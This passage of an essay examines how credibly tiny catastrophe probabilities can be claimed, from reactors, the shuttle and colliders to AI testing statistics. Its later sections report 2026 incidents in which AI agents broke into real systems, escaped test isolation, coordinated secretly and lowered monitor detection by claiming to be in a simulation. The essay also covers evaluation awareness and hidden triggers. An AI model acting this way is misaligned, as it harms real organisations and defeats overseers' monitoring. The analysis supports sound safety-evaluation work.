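*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares Challenger with AI and points out that the engineers had no large set of shuttle flights to learn from. They could still look at other rockets, and Feynman describes a safety officer who had gone through nearly 2,900 earlier flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Allowing for better parts and inspections, the officer thought a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle was necessarily almost certain to succeed. They were treating the reliability the shuttle needed as an estimate of its actual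 reliability.

Managers also treated safe returns as evidence that the shuttle was safe. Hot gas had eroded but not destroyed the rubber seals in its boosters on earlier flights, so they concluded that the seals had a safety margin. Pieces of foam had also hit the shuttle on many flights before one fatally damaged Columbia's wing. A shuttle with a 1 in 70 chance of disaster per flight returns safely nearly every time, so a couple of dozen safe flights did very little to distinguish it from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

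| Claimed rate | Period | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 14,766 reactor-years | 0.74 | 4 |
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | About 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | About 0.1 | 2 to 4 |
| Shuttle loss, 1 in 100 per flight | 135 flights | 1.35 | 2 |
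| Shuttle loss, 1 in 100,000 per flight | 135 flights | 0.00135 | 2 |

The errors in the table grow as the claimed rates shrink. This is partly a selection effect, since a risk correctly put at one in a billion would have caused no accidents to include. But nobody can tell those correct figures from incorrect ones that no accident has yet contradicted.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one particular way for the aircraft's systems to fail, such as losing all control of the tail. It is easily mistaken for the accident rate of the whole aircraft. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the rule, explains the reasoning. Older airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight-hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they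 allowed all system faults together to cause one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share.

The famous number is thus a measured accident rate divided by a guess. For AI catastrophes there is no measured rate to divide.

No manufacturer could fly an aircraft for long enough to test the figure directly, so engineers argue for it from the failure rates of parts, much as Rasmussen's team did. Suppose an aircraft has two independent flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fault in a shared power supply, that chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times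 the limit.

Regulators know this reasoning is fragile and don't rely on it alone. They forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. For software, they require a more demanding process of design and checking when a bug would have worse consequences, and they don't ask for a failure probability.

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX underestimated a fatal fault. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds, so it classed the fault as less than catastrophic and let MCAS rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, the sensor reading was wrong, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew lost control. The two crashes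 killed 346 people.

The one-in-a-billion limit never applied to this 737 MAX fault, because Boeing had put it in a category with a looser limit. Boeing's error was in its assumption about how pilots would react. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off.

A good estimate of the risk didn't prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the calculation.

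### The chance that the argument is wrong

In most of these cases, the disaster exposed a mistake in someone's reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how the possibility of such mistakes affects a very small risk figure. People who write a safety assessment can only estimate P(X|A), the probability that the catastrophe occurs (X) given that their safety argument is sound (A). They can't fully allow for their own error, because that would take another argument, which could also be wrong.

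The reader wants P(X), the probability of the catastrophe itself. If it happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, and it can't have been both, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a safety assessment puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

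(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the assessment. A more impressive calculation wouldn't help. If the assessors had reached 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the second term.

The imagined AI developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is large enough that it could still hold after this sort of correction, though not easily. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 should the argument prove flawed, the figure can hold with a chance of a flaw just under 1 in 10. If the risk would instead be 1 in 10, the chance of a flaw has to be below 1 in 1,000.

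Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One estimate implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top journals get. That is a loose guide to safety assessments, since many flawed papers never get retracted and physicists may make fewer mistakes than biologists. Ord and colleagues therefore split the problem into parts. For an argument to be sound, its theory must be adequate, the model its authors build from that theory must be adequate, and their calculations must be correct:

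P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

Competent people have made mistakes in each part. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its heat loss, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they try hard to avoid errors. Ord and colleagues suggest that risk analysts might be more careful than that, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and they take 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation.

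### Particle colliders

Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000, physicists put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

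Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that argument. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out an error in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. But when they corrected for this, they got a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original bound.

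The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008, had a better-constructed safety case. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments about black holes, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If it was stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

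Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At the same conference Toby Ord, one of the three who devised the formula, argued that physicists shouldn't switch the collider on. Mangano objected furiously: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." The exchange appears in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. A correction from Ord, added later, gives his overall estimate as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which is at least 34 orders of magnitude above Mangano's figures.

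Ord and colleagues considered what would follow if society accepted 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, that would allow a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million of a disaster that killed everyone. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

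Mangano seems to have the stronger argument about that last number. The LHC could destroy the Earth only if several strange things were all true of physics, and a mistake in a safety paper doesn't make any of them true. But a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ is not believable either. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were both 1 in a million, the resulting risk would be 10⁻¹². The LHC has since run without disaster, but Ord would have expected that too, so it doesn't settle the matter.

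### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, asked whether the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it couldn't. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller analysis in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated 1946, a year after the first test, Trinity. They compared the energy that fusion would release in very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They gave no probability and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental data made further work desirable.

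The figure of "three in a million" that often accompanies this story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, who had been one of the project's leaders. She reported that Compton would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton gave no such number in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, where he recalled demanding a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe rejected the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, insisting that ignition was impossible and that there had never been a probability to calculate.

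Most likely, Compton or Buck turned a memory of great caution into a number about seventeen years later. At most, the number was a limit Compton had in mind. Nobody has found a calculation that produced it, so the case is poor evidence that scientists once estimated an extinction risk and accepted it.

Ord's formula still applies to Bethe's "impossible." P(X|A) is then zero, so the whole risk is in the second term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong. Bomb designers did make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 the designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly left one form of lithium out of their model of the reaction. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

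### How far the objection goes

Mangano was right that anyone can allege a hidden flaw in anything. Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They answer that because there is no plausible way it could, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

A more general answer is that when a safety argument is flawed, people fall back on the risk estimate they would have held without it. For a pencil, that estimate is practically zero. For a collider, it is very low, and correcting the flaw in the RHIC argument lowered it further. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are "very far from tiny", so a developer whose safety argument failed would have much more reason for concern than CERN would.

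Combining arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, can help. If three independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But arguments by the same people about the same system are rarely independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

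Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety assessments at face value, a claimed risk of 1 in a billion would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

The best defence of the small figures is that they improved safety even when they were wrong. Before Rasmussen, regulators worried mostly about huge pipe breaks. His team found that small leaks contributed more to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with one, when a relief valve stuck open. His team hadn't foreseen the sequence that followed, in which operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. The team also identified the loss of all electrical power as a serious danger, and the NRC eventually made a rule about it in 1988.

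Those benefits came from ranking the dangers, which Rasmussen's team could do fairly well without getting the total risk right. They also depended on someone acting on the findings. Six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't yet reflect the team's findings on small leaks and human error.

### What AI lacks and what it shares

Rasmussen's team could defend their list of accidents because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and they understood how fuel melts. Nobody has found a comparable event that every AI catastrophe would require.

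Engineers in other fields had failure rates for the parts of their systems. AI developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, and they can explain only fragments of how the resulting mass of numbers works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, such as aviation's ban on single points of failure. The paper argues that AI needs both too, but that the opacity of current models makes firm guarantees very hard to provide.

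Reactors and aircraft also improved through accidents that fell short of catastrophe. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) gives the example of a small experimental reactor in Idaho whose operators lost control of the chain reaction. Designers afterwards had to ensure that a reactor's own physics would damp down any rise in power. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly chance of a reported accident or incident at a reactor fell from 1 percent in 1963 to 0.4 percent in 2010, although a smaller data set showed no clear trend. AI developers also have plenty of minor incidents to learn from. But a reactor design stays in service for decades, while developers replace their models within a year or so, and lessons about one model may not hold for the next. Unlike reactors, AI models also have millions of users, some of whom try to make them fail.

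AI developers could repeat the mistakes that spoiled the figures in other industries. They can overlook a common cause of several failures, as the reactor analysts did, or assume that people will catch the machine's errors in time, as Boeing did. Their managers are under the same pressure to launch as NASA's were. The nuclear industry's later figures were more believable because, by 1979, its regulator had commissioned a critical review of its own study, published the result and withdrawn its support for the headline number.

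## What testing can show and how many tests it takes

An AI developer can run its model millions of times and count the failures, whereas nobody can build a thousand nuclear reactors to see how many melt down. Even if the model never fails, the number of runs gives an upper bound on its failure rate at a chosen confidence level. That bound falls slowly, since making it ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs without a failure. It holds only if the runs resemble real use and don't influence one another, and if someone notices any failure.

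### The rule of three

Call the chance of failure on any one trial p. A trial might be a conversation, a task or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record would be a surprise, and they usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

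p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer that sees no failures in n independent trials can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 per trial therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. Meeting aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the developer needs over 50 percent more trials to claim the same bound.

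A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers catch each failure with probability s, the failures they see occur at a rate of p × s. The rule then limits only that product, and the bound on p becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

| Bound per trial | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | For 95% confidence, if reviewers catch one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
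| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 30 billion |

The imagined developer's bound of 1 in 10,000 covers a full year of use. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* to explain why rare failures matter. If each message carried its own small chance of starting a catastrophe, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 9 quadrillion to meet the yearly bound. At ChatGPT's rate, collecting enough messages without a catastrophe to show this would take 30,000 years.

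### Why testing can't establish ultra-reliable software

Two papers made this case against software testing in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the possible ways to reduce the number of tests needed. One is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate, but reaching the failure rates that aircraft need would still take an impractical amount of testing.

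Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and then use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, the whole system could have a tiny failure rate even if each version had a modest one. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million test cases in the 1980s, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers could confirm independence at the required level only by testing the combined system for the same impossible length of time. An AI developer relies on the same assumption if it uses a second model to monitor the first and multiplies their failure rates.

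Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After one year without failure, the chance of a second is only 50 percent. To reach a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure in the coming year, the system would need to have run for almost 10,000 years without failure. Anyone who claims such a figure after a year of testing must be relying mostly on what they believed before the tests began.

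### What prior belief has to supply

Conservative Bayesian inference makes that starting belief explicit. Peter Bishop and colleagues developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Assessors rarely know enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, so under this method they state one or two beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

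For example, assessors may believe with probability θ that a system is practically flawless. They want to claim that its failure rate is at most b. The least favourable assumption puts the rest of their belief just above b, where the claim is false but the system still passes as many tests as possible. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the claim after n clean trials is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

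If b is 1 in 10,000 and the required confidence is 95 percent, assessors who start out 50 percent sure that the system is practically flawless need about 29,400 clean trials, nearly the same as under the rule of three. Those who start out 90 percent sure still need 7,500, about a quarter as many, and those who start out only 10 percent sure need 51,400.

The starting belief also has to be stronger than the claim. If assessors believe only that the failure rate is probably below b, the true rate could be just below b or just above it, and tests can't distinguish the two. In the worst case, their confidence that the rate is below b never rises, however many trials the system passes.

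The method more easily supports a claim about the chance that the next trial fails. With θ at 50 percent, that chance is at most about 0.28/n, so 2,800 clean trials bring it under 1 in 10,000. Each clean trial makes high failure rates less plausible, and those rates would contribute most to the risk.

For a simple shutdown program in a power plant, the starting belief can come from reading and analysing the code. AI developers can't yet read a model that way, so it is hard to see what would justify even 50 percent confidence that the model is practically flawless.

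### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates too low to measure directly with the number of trials they have. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that when failures are much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n almost always contains none. A sample much smaller than 10 billion therefore can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion from one ten billion times smaller.

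The researchers tested four ways of doing better on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by modern standards. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular token. They fed in random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they ran about 4.3 billion strings to measure how often each token was the top choice, then picked tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate those frequencies from only 65,536 runs.

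Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the normal probability of an input x and Q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each hit counts as

P(x)/Q(x)

of a hit. An input made a thousand times more common thus counts as a thousandth.

The other two methods fit a pattern to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate it to extreme values, without searching for a failing input. The better one splits each internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method works only if the two parts vary independently.

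Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it works only if it finds some failures. Wu and Hilton give the counterexample of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the output's probability as zero, even though the true probability is easy to work out by treating the output as random. A model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour could cause the same error.

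Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for this using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each stage, so nine stages with a 1 in 10 chance each would give one in a billion. It was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. The recombination method tended to overestimate, which is safer if underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

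Even the frequencies treated as true are imprecise for events this rare. A token with a frequency of one in a billion turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that people might use, all of which had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

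Drawing that many answers takes a lot of computation, so they altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled from it, and reweighted the results. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers with no harmful ones among them would support a bound of only 1 in 167. But they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which can't confirm anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. They also relied on another AI model, which makes mistakes, to judge which answers were harmful.

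Liu and colleagues estimate how often a rare output occurs without building an unsafe version of the model. They pause the model at intervals as it writes, copy the drafts that seem to be heading towards the rare output, discard some of the others, and adjust how much each draft counts so that the average stays correct. They tested this on a small story-writing model, using a toxic output that occurs about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best variant was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Over 40 repeats its estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000, but their spread was 2 in 100,000, larger than the frequency being estimated. A developer who ran it once could easily get a figure that was far too low.

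The method does work well when the definition of failure changes after the samples are collected. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of "toxic", their best variants could reuse the old samples and give estimates within a few percent of the correct value, while two rival methods gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer also needs to know what happens when users send far more queries than it tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts how high these will rise as the number of queries grows.

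Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. This lets them use 1,000 test queries to forecast the score of the worst query out of 100,000.

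They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72 percent fell within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to measure, as a stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

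If a method's average error is 50-fold, a developer that wanted to claim 1 in 10,000 would want a forecast below 1 in 500,000, and even that might not be enough, because some errors were much larger than the average. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times more queries than the test set, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold jump. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far but haven't checked, because the check would take billions of queries. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries.

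### How AI breaks the assumptions

That assumption is a weak one for AI. People find new uses for a model after its release, and clean tests reveal nothing about kinds of task that the tests left out. If a share w of real tasks is of a new kind, then the bound on the overall failure rate is

w + (1 − w) × 3/n

because every task of the new kind might fail. If one task in a thousand is new, no amount of testing on the old kinds can bring the bound below 1 in 1,000. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

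Some users look for failures on purpose. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. For another, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance from zero to 14 percent. An average over random wordings understates the risk from an attacker who can keep the wording that works. If only 1 in 10,000 prompts gets past a model's defences, someone who tries 10,000 different prompts has a 63 percent chance of success.

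The model can affect s, the chance that a reviewer notices a failure. Anthropic replayed one of its incidents to a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. Because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A developer that measured s on failures without such claims would overestimate it for cases like this one.

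Runs of the same model are also less independent than they look. Copies share the same weaknesses, so if one fails in a given scenario, others probably will too. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters. With m runs in each scenario and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios 300 times each, and the correlation is 0.1. The 30,000 runs are then worth about 970, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320.

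Agents that communicate are even more closely linked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If these had been 1,200 independent trials, they would put the rate at which agents join such an attack between 55 and 61 percent. Because the agents communicated, the result is closer to one trial with one failure, which is consistent with almost any rate.

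### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, creates a statistical problem of its own. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in real use it fails at rate p. Only the unrecognised tests carry information, so with imperfect reviewers the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s × (1 − a))

If the model recognises nine tests in ten and reviewers catch half the failures, 30,000 trials with no observed failures support a bound of 1 in 500, but they support no bound if the model recognises every test.

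Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. Developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything they think. A scenario that gives a model the chance to cause a catastrophe is also probably easier to recognize as a test than an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet, so *a* could be highest in the tests that matter most.

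Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and had an automated auditor try to draw out misbehaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The test might therefore overstate the danger, but Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was on the real internet.

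With 150 runs, sampling error is only 6 to 8 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how often real use resembles the test, which Anthropic doesn't know. The simulation estimates only the chance of harm when a situation like the test arises. The rate of such failures in deployment is that chance multiplied by the chance that such a situation arises.

### What the 2026 incidents can bound

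The clearest counts come from *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, which had internet access and ran without their developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

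One of the 10 runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 9 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21 percent. If those 43 runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 10 to 36 percent, but one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The true interval is therefore wider, and it applies only to this challenge in this configuration. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

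Refuting a low failure rate takes far fewer runs than supporting one. Suppose a developer had claimed that Mythos 5 would do this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs under these conditions. Supporting that claim would take 3,000 runs without a failure. But the 43 runs here would discredit it even if the nine failures were counted as one, because the chance of seeing any failure in 43 runs would be only about 4 percent if the claim were true.

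The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, but this is weaker evidence because it only bounds their average rate at about 7 percent. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If the scan found no such behaviour and did not miss any, it would support an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 per transcript.

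Anthropic has far more data. After its first scan missed an incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts, but the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system in most of those transcripts. Six of the seven runs were among the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first scan, which covered only cybersecurity tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The rate in that scan was about 1 in 23,500, almost 3,000 times higher. Counting only runs where the connection was open and the task had no permitted solution would raise the rate again.

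Finding all four known incidents also doesn't prove that the search catches everything. A search that caught only 47 percent of incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all four. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find. The search is good evidence that such attacks were rare in Anthropic's past tests and training, but it can't bound their rate when customers use the models, because the tasks and safeguards are different.

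### Testing for what a model cannot do

A developer could avoid running millions of trials by showing that its model lacks an ability the catastrophe requires. A few dozen well-chosen tasks might be enough to show this, but only if the model fails them.

METR (2026) tried to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities before its release by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". METR would have to develop more hard tasks to set a bound from testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models, some poor choices Mythos 5 had made in an open-ended research task,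 and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

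## What experts and forecasters estimate

When tests can't settle a question, people rely on judgement, as METR did with Mythos 5. Researchers have tried to make such judgements more systematic through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from experts. Published estimates of the probability of an AI disaster by 2030 range from one in a million to one in two. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions, but some of it remains when they answer the same one.

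### Asking AI researchers

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline, and it covered outcomes in which nobody dies.

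Other respondents got different versions of the question. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5 percent, but naming the cause as human inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from all causes. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version, and people tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. Still, a twofold change from wording alone is a reason not to read much into the exact figure.

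These are the latest results available from the series. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its October 2025 methods *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds of questions between which the experts saw one another's reasons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm for the years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

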